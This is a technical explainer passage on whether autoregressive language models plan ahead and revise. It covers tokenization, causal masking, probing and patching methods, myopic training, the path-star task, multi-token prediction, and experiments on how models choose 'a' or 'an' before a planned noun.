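# Do autoregressive language models plan ahead and recover from commitments?

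## What planning, commitment and revision mean for a model that writes word by word

An autoregressive language model writes text one small piece at a time, basing each piece on all the text before it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use these models. At each step the model produces only probabilities for the next piece, and it cannot take back a piece it has already written. Yet these models finish rhyming couplets, write working software and complete long proofs, tasks for which a person would usually plan ahead and sometimes revise.

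Researchers want to know whether the models do anything similar. Four terms help to distinguish their findings. Preparation is any computation at one point in a text that helps at a later point. Planning is a kind of preparation in which the model represents a word or idea it has not yet written, and that representation shapes the words leading up to it. Commitment is the point after which a word, a reading or an answer no longer changes. Revision is the replacement of a reading or answer the model had already adopted. Some of the evidence comes from interpretability research, which examines the numbers inside a model. The rest comes from models' behaviour, often in experiments borrowed from psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. The question also matters in practice because people who supervise AI systems read the reasoning that models write out, and they learn less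 from it if a model had settled on its answer before it began writing.

### From text to probabilities

The pieces of text are called tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and most English tokens are whole words. Other languages need more tokens per word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title by Einstein. The usual way to build the vocabulary is to start with single characters and repeatedly merge the most frequent adjacent pair into a new symbol. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, demonstrate this on the string "abcababc". Merging "ab" into "d" gives "dcddc", and merging "dc" into "e" gives "ede". Repeating this over a large body of text produces a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, in which a common word is a single token and a rare word is split into several.

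To get probabilities for the next token, the program runs its neural network once over the text so far. This is called a forward pass. In nearly all current models, the network is a transformer. It replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state. The network uses the last position's hidden state after the final layer to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the resulting probabilities add up to one.

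Each layer has a feedforward part, which processes each position separately, and an attention part, which moves information between positions. At each position, attention scores how well that position's vector matches the vectors at other positions, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted average of information from those positions to the hidden state. At the word "it", for example, much of the added information may come from a noun twenty words back.

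The network computes a probability for each possible next token, and a separate step, sampling, picks one at random according to those probabilities. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the text begins "So long and thanks for", and the model assigns 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". If sampling picks "all", that word joins the text and the network runs again on the longer text, where "the" now has a probability of 0.77. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, with a low temperature concentrating the probability on the likeliest tokens. Generation stops when sampling picks a special token that marks the end.

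A language model gives every token, easy or hard, one pass through the same stack of layers, and it can get more computation only by producing more tokens. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) contrasts this fixed computation per token with human speech, in which a person can pause when a difficult word takes longer.

### Why a good next word does not prove a plan

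Writing from left to right looks like a handicap for anything that needs foresight. Probability theory gives no support to that impression. By the chain rule, the probability of any text of n tokens is a product of next-token probabilities:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". The equation holds for every distribution over texts, including texts whose writers began with the last line and worked backwards. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) also goes in the opposite direction, deriving next-token probabilities from the probabilities of complete texts. It adds up those probabilities over the possible last tokens, then over the tokens before those, and so on back to the start. Dividing each total by the total for the text one token shorter gives the next-token probabilities.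 Each distribution over whole texts corresponds to exactly one set of next-token probabilities, and vice versa.

A toy case makes this concrete. Take the opening "For breakfast she ate" and suppose that only five endings are possible.

| Ending | Probability |
|---|---|
| a banana | 0.35 |
| an apple | 0.25 |
| an orange | 0.20 |
| a pear | 0.10 |
| an egg | 0.10 |

An ideal predictor, one whose probabilities match these exactly, must give "an" the total probability of all endings that begin with "an", which is 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.55. The word "a" gets the remaining 0.45. Such a total is called a prefix probability, which *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) defines as the probability that a text drawn from the model extends a given beginning. After "an", the probability of "apple" is 0.25 / 0.55, or about 0.45. Multiplying this by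 the 0.55 for "an" gives back the 0.25 in the table.

So the probability of "an" is a sum over everything that could follow it, and doesn't single out any one ending. Here the most likely ending is "a banana", but the most likely next word is "an", so a program that always takes the most likely next word will write "an apple" instead.

Suppose one program draws a whole ending from the table, keeps it in memory and writes it out word by word. Another stores no ending. It draws an article with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, then draws a noun that fits. Over many runs both produce the five endings at exactly the same rates, so nobody could tell from their output that only the first plans in the plainest sense of the word. A program could also arrive at the 0.55 without any representation of apples or eggs, by counting how often "an" follows these four words in a large library. Counting fails on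 a sentence that nobody has written before, so a correct "an" there is better evidence that the coming noun played a part, though still indirect.

Real models only approximate the ideal. With a vocabulary of ten thousand tokens, there are 10⁸⁰ possible continuations of twenty tokens, so no program can add them up one by one. Blondel and colleagues conclude that an autoregressive model can look ahead in principle, if training finds the right function. They add that this is difficult because a network given only the past tokens must implicitly compute a quantity that depends on all possible futures. For some distributions, this is infeasible. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) cites a 2021 result by Lin and colleagues that certain next-token probabilities take computing resources that grow faster than any polynomial, and are hard even to approximate.

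Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore define planning by what happens inside the model, and they set two conditions. First, the model must have an internal representation of a word that causes it to write that word later than the next token, which they call forward planning. Second, the same representation must cause the model to write a context into which the word fits, which they call backward planning. In the breakfast sentence, a representation of "apple" would have to cause the model to write "apple" and also make it more likely to write "an" beforehand.

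Hanna and Ameisen give "The capital of Texas is Austin" as a counterexample. A model may represent Austin as early as the token "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. They still don't call this planning, because the model would presumably have written "is" anyway. This standard is stricter than everyday usage, in which a person who knows from the third word how a sentence will end has planned the ending, even if the words in between needed no adjustment. The looser term "lookahead" covers such cases, because it means any information in a hidden state about tokens later than the next one, whether or not the model uses it.

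### A word, a reading and an answer

A model can commit itself to a token, to an interpretation or to an answer, and the three need not happen together.

The emitted token is the simplest kind of commitment. Once a token is sampled, every later forward pass takes it as given. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, in *Thinking into the Future*, see this as a weakness because the model must settle on a single choice at every step and cannot explore several continuations. Some critics add that early mistakes must therefore compound. But the model can still adapt what it writes next. Suppose its hidden states favour "apple", but it samples "a" instead of "an". It can't change the article, but it can drop the planned word and write "a banana", or keep it and write "a crisp apple".

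An internal reading is a model's interpretation of text it has already received. After "She walked down to the bank", the bank may be a financial institution or the side of a river. The model doesn't have to choose at that point, and its hidden states may represent both readings at different strengths. This makes it hard to tell when the model commits to one. Researchers have to infer it from the probabilities the model assigns to continuations or from measurements of its hidden states. A reading that looked settled can still change when a later word contradicts it, as happens when people read garden-path sentences, whose openings invite a wrong interpretation.

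The final answer is the one that stands when the model stops writing. Asked for 17 times 23, a model might write "381", check the multiplication and finish with "391". The "381" stays in the text, but the model's answer has changed. A model may also have settled on 391 before it writes the first line of working. Where an answer appears in the text is therefore a poor guide to when the model arrived at it. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) likewise notes that a hidden state recorded before the output may still come after the model has committed internally.

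### What the causal mask rules out

The model can't change the hidden states behind its earlier text any more than the text itself, because each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. A causal mask enforces this. *Language Modeling, Transformers*, a 2026 University of Washington lecture, describes the mask as a number added to each match score before the scores become weights. The number is 0 when the other position is the same or earlier and minus infinity when it is later. Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, later positions get no weight. In the lecture's example, "The cat sat on the mat", "cat" draws on "mat" with a value of 0.30 without the mask and zero with it.

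The sentences "She walked down to the bank and lay in the grass" and "She walked down to the bank and withdrew fifty dollars" use "bank" in different senses, but the model's hidden states at that token are identical in every layer. Later words such as "grass" can't change these states, because each position gets information only from itself and the positions before it. This holds both for text the model writes and for a prompt it receives all at once, even though the hardware may process the whole prompt in parallel.

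Any revision therefore has to happen at later positions. At "grass", attention can retrieve the information stored at "bank", and the layers above can combine the two into the riverside reading. The hidden states at "grass" and after hold this new reading. The states at "bank" don't change, and later positions can still draw on them, so a discarded reading may still have some influence. The model can also revise in its written output, by stating a correction or repeating the sentence. If it repeats the sentence, the second "bank" gets its own hidden states, which can draw on "grass" in the first copy.

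The order of the layers imposes a further limit. A layer at one position reads what the layer below it produced at earlier positions, so if a model works out a result only in its top layers, the lower layers at the next position have no access to it. The emitted token is the only route from the top of the network back to the bottom. When a model writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes input that all the layers can work on.

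These limits are specific to autoregressive models. BERT, which fills in blanks, uses context from both sides of each blank. Diffusion language models, which Baptista and colleagues describe as an emerging alternative, work on an entire sequence at once.

### Finding a plan inside the network

We can't tell the two breakfast programs apart by their output alone, so some of the evidence has to come from hidden states. Researchers have four main tools for studying these states.

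A probe is a small classifier trained to extract information from hidden states. To test for lookahead, a researcher might collect thousands of hidden states at the word "ate", note which noun the model went on to write each time, train the probe on most of these pairs and test it on the rest. If the probe predicts the noun more accurately than chance, the hidden states carry information about the noun.

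Activation patching changes the model's internal state. The researcher runs the model on two texts, copies a hidden state from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. A related method, ablation, sets part of the network to zero. ILLC's *Intro to Interpretability* (2025), a set of teaching slides from the University of Amsterdam, illustrates this with the sentence "The war lasted from 1732 to 17". The model gives "35" a probability of 0.40. Setting the output of one component to zero lowers this to 0.15, so that component evidently contributes to the prediction.

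Steering pushes the model in a chosen direction, either by adding a vector to its hidden states or by strengthening a signal already in them. For example, adding a vector associated with "orange" at the word "ate" might make the model write "an orange". This would show that the model responds to such a signal, but not whether it produces a comparable one without intervention. A strong enough push can also put the network into states that it would never reach by itself.

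For each of these methods, researchers need something meaningful to read or change. The individual numbers in a hidden state rarely qualify, because one number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. Sparse features are meant to separate those concepts. Hanna and Ameisen use transcoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to reproduce the output of a model's feedforward parts using a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given text. Ideally, each entry in the list, called a feature, is active for only one concept. To label a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most and the tokens whose probability it raises. They can then trace how one feature strengthens another on the way to the output. The method is approximate because a transcoder reproduces the original network imperfectly. The tracing also takes the model's attention weights as given,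 so it doesn't explain why the model attended where it did.

Of these tools, probes take the least effort to use, and their results are the easiest to misread. As Hanna and Ameisen point out, a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although counting in twos takes no planning. A capable probe may also learn to work out the likely ending from what the hidden states contain about the text so far, even if the model never did. Wu and colleagues warn that probing then overestimates what the model represents. Information may also be present without affecting what the model does. Sion cites 2021 work by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes accurately recovered properties that the models did not need for their task. To show that a model uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change that information and see the model's behaviour change.

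Sion's own experiments show how easily a probe can mislead in either direction. In small rule-based worlds described in text, they tested whether a model's hidden states reveal where a path it did not choose would have led. The main probe got 2.0 per cent of paired cases right, while a baseline that had only the text and the model's choice got 19.5 per cent. A follow-up design had a loophole, because a probe that could identify the chosen option could find the other by elimination. With that loophole closed, accuracy was 52.1 per cent where guessing gives 50, a difference well within chance. Sion does not conclude that the model held no information about the other path, since a different probe, or one applied elsewhere in the network, might have found it.

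## Does training make a model prepare for later words?

Pretraining, where language models do most of their learning, can reward a model for preparing for later words. It runs the model over existing text and scores its prediction of each next token. The score gives no explicit credit for anticipating a word five tokens away, but when the model predicts later tokens, it uses attention to draw on hidden states from earlier positions. An earlier hidden state that holds something useful improves those later predictions, which are also scored.

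### How a later error changes an earlier computation

The score at each position, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Training adds up the losses over a text and uses the gradient of the total to adjust each weight in the direction that lowers it. The loss at position j depends on the computation at every earlier position i, so part of its gradient passes back through attention into that computation.

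A model uses the same weights θ at every position, which mixes these contributions together. To separate them, Wu and colleagues treat the weights at each position as a separate copy, θᵢ, and set all the copies equal after taking the derivatives. With L for the total loss and ℓⱼ for the loss at position j, the gradient splits in two:

∂L/∂θ = Σᵢ ∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The first sum contains the effect of each position's computation on its own prediction, and the second contains its effect on later predictions. The second sum's terms are called off-diagonal because they lie to one side of the diagonal in a grid with a row for each i and a column for each j. A text of 64 tokens has 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal ones. Even so, in Pythia-410M, an open research model, the diagonal part of the gradient was larger than the off-diagonal part throughout training.

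In 2024, Wu and colleagues were the first to ask whether the off-diagonal terms explain why hidden states contain information about later tokens. Their pre-caching hypothesis is that the model computes something at one position because later positions will need it, even if it is irrelevant to the next token. Their breadcrumbs hypothesis is that the model computes only what helps with the next token, and the same information happens to help later. After "For breakfast she ate", for example, working out which foods are likely helps the model choose between "a" and "an", and then choose the noun. A probe could find food information at "ate" under either hypothesis.

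The test is to train a model without the off-diagonal terms, a method called myopic training. A myopic model can still read earlier hidden states, but training doesn't adjust those states to improve later predictions. The myopia gap is the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best ordinary one. If the gap is large, good predictions depend on pre-caching, but if it is small, breadcrumbs are nearly enough.

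### A task that requires preparation

To check that transformers can learn to pre-cache at all, Wu and colleagues built a task around numbers. At each position n the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The correct output is

yₙ = zₙ × [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) × xₙ

The model has to repeat the current number when the switch is off, and add up the sines of the previous ten numbers when it is on. The sine of the current number never helps at its own position, so a model that computes it there can only be preparing for later positions. A two-layer transformer can compute one sine per position in its first layer, then add ten of them in its second. Without that preparation, it has to compute all ten sines in a single layer.

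With p = 0.3, the ordinary model reached a normalized loss of 0.0030 and the myopic model 1.03. Always outputting zero gives a loss of 1.26. At p = 0.01, where there is a 90 per cent chance that a given sine will never be needed, the losses were 0.096 and 1.10 respectively. Linear probes also found the current sine in the ordinary model's first-layer hidden states. The probes could not have computed it from x, since x and sin(10x) have almost no linear relationship.

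Multiplication gave a similar result. Wu and colleagues wrote each number with its last digit first and added zeros after the digits, which gave the model extra positions to compute in before it had to answer. Padding each number to ten digits instead of five improved the ordinary model, but the myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39 to 5 per cent. Predicting the next zero requires no arithmetic, so a model could learn to use those positions only from the loss on later tokens.

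### How much preparation ordinary text requires

Text needed much less preparation. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 4.6 million short passages. Cross-entropy (average loss per token) was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a model that could see only the current token. Access to past tokens therefore lowered the loss by 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93, about 94 per cent as much, with myopic training, which gives the model no training signal to prepare for later tokens.

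The myopic model did better at the beginning of a passage, where it could use all its computation to predict the next token, but fell behind as the passage went on. The researchers then measured how much next-token accuracy the ordinary model gives up by training another model that used the ordinary model's hidden states for earlier tokens but was optimized only for its own next prediction. It reached 3.26, only 0.02 better than the ordinary model.

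In the Pythia family, the gap grew with model size, from 70 million parameters to 2.8 billion, the largest Wu and colleagues tested. They concluded that pre-caching matters more in larger models. However, these runs started from weights produced by ordinary training, so the gap may partly reflect how much the change of training method hurt each model's performance.

Factors other than size also matter. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained four-layer models on simple children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, a gap six times GPT-2's even though the models were much smaller. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well on both kinds of model, so the myopic ones had not failed at basic syntax. The clearest sign of pre-caching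 was in a feature representing how far through the story a passage came.

### Which features serve later words

Rofin and colleagues identified a third way for a model to acquire information that the next prediction doesn't need. Because every position uses the same weights, a computation that training develops for one position also runs at others, where it may be useless. They call this circuit sharing. A probe can therefore find a feature at a position even when computing it there doesn't help predict the next token or any later one.

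They then examined the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open Google model. A sparse autoencoder, a relative of the transcoder, had already split the hidden states of one layer into about 16,000 features. For each feature, the researchers found texts in which it was strongly active, set it to zero at the token where it peaked, and measured how much the model's predictions shifted over the following tokens. They divided the total shift in later predictions by the shift in the next-token prediction. A high ratio means that the feature mainly affects later predictions.

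Features for computer code were common at both extremes. One for class and method definitions had a ratio of 13,711, and one for the article "An" had a ratio of 0.011. Preparing for later text is useful in code because an opening line can determine what is allowed many lines later.

To see which features contribute to lookahead, Rofin and colleagues trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from a single hidden state. They compared the directions the map relied on with each feature's direction. At every distance, features with high ratios matched the map's directions less well than features that mainly served the present prediction. The researchers call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

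This test provides good evidence about lookahead that a linear map can extract. But a model may do a lot of preparation that the test doesn't count as lookahead. For example, a feature that tracks an unfinished function definition could affect dozens of later tokens without indicating which token comes fifth. A correlation across 14,565 features could also miss a few that represent particular upcoming words. Researchers look for those features with steering and ablation instead.

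### A planning task that next-token training fails to teach

The sine task and the story models show that the losses on later predictions can train a model to prepare for them. This can happen only if those predictions are hard to make without preparation. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a task in which the later predictions are easy without preparation, and ordinary training fails on it.

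The task uses a path-star graph, in which several separate paths lead out from one central node. The model receives the connections in random order, along with a start and a goal, and has to write the path between them. Here is a small example with two paths:

- Connections: 9→4, 7→5, 3→9, 2→8, 7→3, 5→2
- Start: 7
- Goal: 8
- Correct answer: 7, 5, 2, 8

After 7, the model must choose between 5 and 3, and nothing next to the 7 shows which is correct. The simplest method is to work backwards from the goal: 2 leads to 8, 5 leads to 2, and 7 leads to 5. The model has to do this internally before it writes the 5, so it must find the later nodes first.

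During training, though, the model predicts each token from the correct answer so far, not from its own output, a procedure called teacher forcing. To predict the 2, it sees the 5 and needs only to find the connection that begins with 5. It can then predict the 8 from the 2 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was watching its trainer for signs of when to stop tapping.

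Models learn the shortcut quickly, and after that they can learn the real method only from the first choice. That choice is right only if every step of the backward search is right, so a nearly correct procedure lowers the loss no more than a useless one. If a model had ten candidate operations for each of five steps, it would have to find one combination among 100,000 without any signal that it was getting closer. The off-diagonal gradients don't help, because once the model predicts the later nodes correctly by looking up connections, the losses on those nodes are close to zero and produce almost no gradient.

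Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a different kind of network, on 200,000 graphs. The models fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape their accuracy was about 1/d, where d is the number of paths. Guessing the first step at random would give the same accuracy. When the researchers supplied a wrong first node, the models nearly always followed the path from that node to its end.

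Two changes to the training confirmed the diagnosis. The first made the models write the path backwards, from goal to start. Even small models trained from scratch then solved the task, because each node followed from the one before. The second replaced the answer tokens in the input with identical dummy tokens, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. Models trained this way failed on most graphs but succeeded on some easier ones, where they learned the nodes nearest the goal first.

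This problem differs from the compounding of small errors. If a model makes a mistake on 1 per cent of tokens, the chance of at least one mistake in 200 tokens is about 87 per cent. A program that checks the output and backtracks could correct such a model's mistakes, because its individual predictions are good. On the path-star task, however, the model's crucial prediction is no better than chance. The chain rule guarantees that a suitable next-token predictor exists, but training may not find it.

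It is less certain how far the result extends to ordinary language. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that something similar happens with stories, where a writer may invent a backstory before the conflict it will later resolve, but acknowledge that this is hard to test. Their task also requires the model to commit to the first node without writing out any working. A model that could write the path backwards first would face the easy version of the problem.

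Another approach is to change the training text. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) inserted a later node into the training answers as a subgoal, and ordinary next-token training then succeeded on star graphs. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) tested models on a binary-tree task that blocks the Clever Hans cheat. Next-token training began to teach planning on this task, which supports Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation, but still did worse than training on several tokens at once.

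### Training on several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction adds small output modules, called heads, that predict tokens further ahead from the same position. With K extra heads, the training loss becomes

L = L₁ + (λ/K) × (L₂ + … + Lₖ₊₁)

where L₁ is the ordinary next-token loss, L₂ is the loss for the token after that, and so on, and λ sets the weight of the extra predictions. In the small graph above, heads at the start node would have to predict 2 and 8 before seeing the 5. The shortcut is no longer available to them, and the model gets a direct reward for finding the end of the path early. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* found that this solves the star-graph task where next-token training fails.

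Multi-token prediction is now common. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3 and V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models trained with it. Developers use it partly to speed up generation. The extra heads can draft several tokens with little compute, and the main model then checks them together and keeps those that agree with its own predictions.

Multi-token prediction can help models solve Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. To make 45 from 2, 3, 5 and 10, one can add 2 and 3, multiply the result by 10 and subtract 5. Someone who starts with 10 ÷ 5 = 2 can no longer reach 45, because the remaining 2, 2 and 3 make at most 12. In *LightMTP*, Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 1.5 billion parameters and tested them on targets they had not seen. Models trained with next-token prediction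 solved 46.4 per cent of the puzzles, and those trained with the best form of multi-token prediction solved 58.9 per cent. Most of the multi-token models also left the target reachable more often after each step. This could reflect planning or just better rules of thumb for opening moves, and the experiment did not look for later steps in the hidden states.

Teoh found that training models of 1.2 billion parameters with three extra heads made their next-token predictions less accurate. The measure was perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss and is lower for better predictions. Before testing the models on mathematics and programming, Teoh removed the extra heads and fine-tuned every model to predict only the next token, so any benefit had to come from the main network.

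| Training | Perplexity | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | HumanEval (programming, best of 64 tries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 10.57 | 47.7% | 24.8% | 39.0% |
| Standard multi-token | 10.89 | 48.6% | 23.2% | 40.9% |
| Soft-MTP | 10.74 | 49.7% | 25.0% | 43.9% |

Teoh traces much of the damage to noise. After "For breakfast she", a head that looks three tokens ahead might have to predict "apple" in one training text and "egg" in another, though nothing so far distinguishes the two texts. The gradient from such a head has two parts. The first pulls the head's prediction towards what the model will predict once it has seen the words in between. The second comes from the difference between that later prediction and the word that actually appears. Relative to its signal, the second part is about four times noisier than the first, yet it makes up roughly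 80 per cent of the multi-token gradient that reaches the main network. Teoh's modification, Soft-MTP, stops the second part from reaching the main network and undoes nearly half of the damage to perplexity.

Other researchers train models to predict representations of later text rather than exact words. Czinczoll and colleagues trained a small head to predict the model's own later hidden states, which can represent upcoming text without specifying a token. Their models' next-token accuracy was almost identical to that of ordinarily trained models, and the best of them solved 56.7 per cent of the Countdown puzzles. In *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models*, Shi, Pearce and colleagues (2026) added predictions of a coarser summary several tokens ahead. Their 1-billion-parameter model solved 11.3 per cent of HumanEval problems on a single try, compared with 9.2 per cent for multi-token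 prediction and 8.8 per cent for next-token training.

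## Choosing a word before its article

English articles can be used to test planning because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the sound of a word the model hasn't written yet. An early investigation, *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, describes a long search for a text that GPT-2 would continue with "an". The search succeeded only with a larger version of the model and a two-part prompt. The prompt was a sentence about picking a pear from a pear tree, followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", and the model gave "an" a probability of 64 per cent. In *We Discovered An Neuron*, clementneo used activation patching to trace much of this prediction to a single unit in the network. But this unit is only the last step in the prediction, and it could be activated by a representation of "apple" or just by a learned tendency to write "an" in certain contexts.

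Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions for latent planning distinguish these possibilities. A representation of the later word must cause the model to write that word, and it must also cause the model to write a context that fits the word. "The capital of Texas is Austin" fails the second condition because "is" would suit any capital. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the noun follows "an", which fits only some nouns. If a representation of "accountant" causes the model to write both "an" and "accountant", the model has planned the noun.

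### Which models write "an"

Hanna and Ameisen assembled 458 descriptions of professions and concrete things, 353 for nouns that take "a" and 105 for nouns that take "an". They put a completed example, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist", before each description because without one the models often continued with something other than an article. They tested five sizes of Qwen-3, an open model family from Alibaba, from 0.6 billion (0.6B) to 14 billion parameters.

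A program that always wrote "a" would be right 77 per cent of the time, so Hanna and Ameisen measured recall for each article separately. Every model chose "a" for more than 80 per cent of the nouns that take it. The 0.6B and 1.7B models never chose "an". Recall of "an" rose through the 4B and 8B models and passed 80 per cent only at 14B.

When the researchers supplied the correct article, even small models usually produced the intended noun, so the smaller models' trouble was not simply in finding it. When the researchers supplied the wrong article, the best models still wrote the intended noun 30 to 40 per cent of the time, producing phrases like "a accountant".

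Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing, the training procedure behind the path-star failure, may be one reason this ability appears so late. A model that fails to predict "an" during training still sees the correct "an" in the text and can predict "accountant" from there. It never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning on text the model wrote itself might encourage it to plan more.

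### Deleting and boosting the planned word

Hanna and Ameisen traced the 14B model's sparse features to see how it arrives at "an". At the word "is", features for accounting are already active. They strengthen features that make words beginning with "acc" more likely, and these strengthen features that make "an" more likely. The accounting features appear to represent the word in any context, even when the model has nothing to plan.

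Hanna and Ameisen then tested whether such features affect the choice of article across the whole set. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at "is" and either raised the probability of the expected noun (or the noun's first part) or had the noun in five of the ten texts that activated it most. They set these features to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one.

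Zeroing the features made the correct article less likely, and multiplying them made it much more likely, but both effects occurred almost entirely with "an". As a control, the researchers multiplied the same number of randomly chosen active features, which did not help.

The difference between the articles makes sense if the model writes "a" by default, which is usually right because "a" is far more common in English. Deleting the noun's features would then leave the article before "biologist" correct, but before "accountant" it would remove what leads the model to write "an". The traced connections fit this account. When models correctly chose "an", more of the influence on the output passed through the planning features than when they failed. For "a", the difference was weaker and in the opposite direction, although about as many planning features were active.

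This limits what we can conclude from the experiment about ordinary prose. Before "a biologist", the model may well represent "biologist", but the article doesn't seem to depend on that representation. This case is more like the Texas sentence than the accountant one.

The 4B and 8B models seem to have the right connections but often don't use them. They had many planning features active when they wrote "an" correctly and notably fewer when they didn't. Boosting these features improved their choices. The two smallest models seldom had any planning features active. The 14B model had many even when it chose the wrong article, so weak noun features can't fully explain its remaining errors.

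### Two simpler explanations

The accounting features might make "an" more likely directly, by coincidence. If their output pointed partly towards the token "an", and another part of the network made both articles more likely after "is", the model would write "an" without using the noun to choose the article. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding all other features at their original values, which left only the direct route to the output. Zeroing the planning features did less damage than before, and multiplying them by five made the model worse as often as better. Most of the original effect must therefore pass through intermediate features, such as those that make "an" more likely.

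They also boosted the planning features while models continued simple children's stories. The models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. This is further evidence that the noun features don't make the articles more likely by themselves. It also suggests that the second half of the plan, shaping the article, depends on context, since the features do this only where the sentence already calls for an article.

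The model might also store "an accountant" as one unit. Writing "an" would then be like writing the first token of a long word, which hardly counts as planning. Hanna and Ameisen address this with a task in which a verb must agree with the number after it, and that number is the answer to a subtraction. For example, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should continue with "is 1". They generated 360 such problems. All the models could write "are", but the two smallest failed on "is" and the 4B model scored just below chance. The 8B and 14B models made no errors. Deleting or boosting the features for the number again changed the verb mainly when the right verb was the rarer one, "is".

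Even if "is 1" were also a stored unit, the model would have to work out 5 − 4 before selecting it, so it would still be choosing the verb based on the number that follows.

In the same task, small models wrote the correct number even after the wrong verb, producing sentences like "there are 1 dog". When the researchers forced "is" where "are" was correct, the 14B and 32B models tended to write "1", which agrees with the verb but gives the wrong answer. These larger models were worse at recovering from the wrong verb because they were more sensitive to grammar.

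The Qwen-3 models showed little evidence of planning for gender agreement in Spanish. The prompt "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" (the sea animal with eight tentacles is) calls for "el pulpo" (the octopus), while other prompts call for nouns that take "la". No model chose "la" for more than 60 per cent of the nouns that need it. Few planning features were active, and changing them had little effect. Some of the active features represented the English word, which has no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen think the cause may be the models' limited Spanish.

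The results were better in Chinese, which Qwen models handle well. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, as in the English "four head of cattle", and the right one depends on the noun. In ten test sentences, the researchers suppressed the features for one noun and boosted those for another. The models switched to the second noun's measure word in 20 to 52 per cent of cases, and larger models generally did so more often. Longer plans were rarer, and the same models showed little backward planning in rhyming couplets.

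### Steering the answer in other models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They wrote questions to elicit particular nouns, such as "eye" and "heart", and averaged the hidden states near the end of each noun's questions. In a new question, they added 1.5 times the difference between two nouns' averages to the hidden state at a single token position. Steering from "eye" towards "heart" made "heart" and "a" more common in the answers and "an" less common. The articles shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models.

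This result is compatible with the finding that small Qwen models never write "an", because the experiments measured different things. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a model would pick the right article unaided, whereas Maar and colleagues tested whether pushing the model towards a noun would change how often each article appeared. A small model can respond to the push even if its own signal is too weak to overcome the preference for "a". Maar and colleagues also found weaker planning in smaller models.

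Their method uses the difference between two averages, which contains everything that distinguishes the two sets of questions and may include a direct preference for one article. The feature experiments largely avoid this weakness. In a small experiment on verbs with Gemma3 27B, the researchers tried to rule out a similar explanation, that steering changes only the verb and the verb then changes the number. One question was "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", and the answer began "Now there". Steering towards 1 made the model write "is" in 93 per cent of its answers and "1" in 58 per cent. If the verb alone had changed the number, typing "is" into the prompt should have worked as well, but the model never wrote "1" when they did this.

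That question was unusually easy to steer. Across the test questions whose answer was 3, steering from 3 to 1 produced "is" 9.4 per cent of the time and "1" 9.0 per cent. Steering from 1 to 3 changed the verb to "are" 52.8 per cent of the time but never produced "3". The experiment therefore supports planning on some questions but doesn't establish it as the usual method.

### How the next word's sound reaches the article

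The model needs to represent more than the noun's spelling, because English has "an hour" and "a university". It also receives tokens, which carry no explicit information about pronunciation. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, investigated how three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters get round this. ("Allomorphs" are different forms of the same word or word part, like "a" and "an".)

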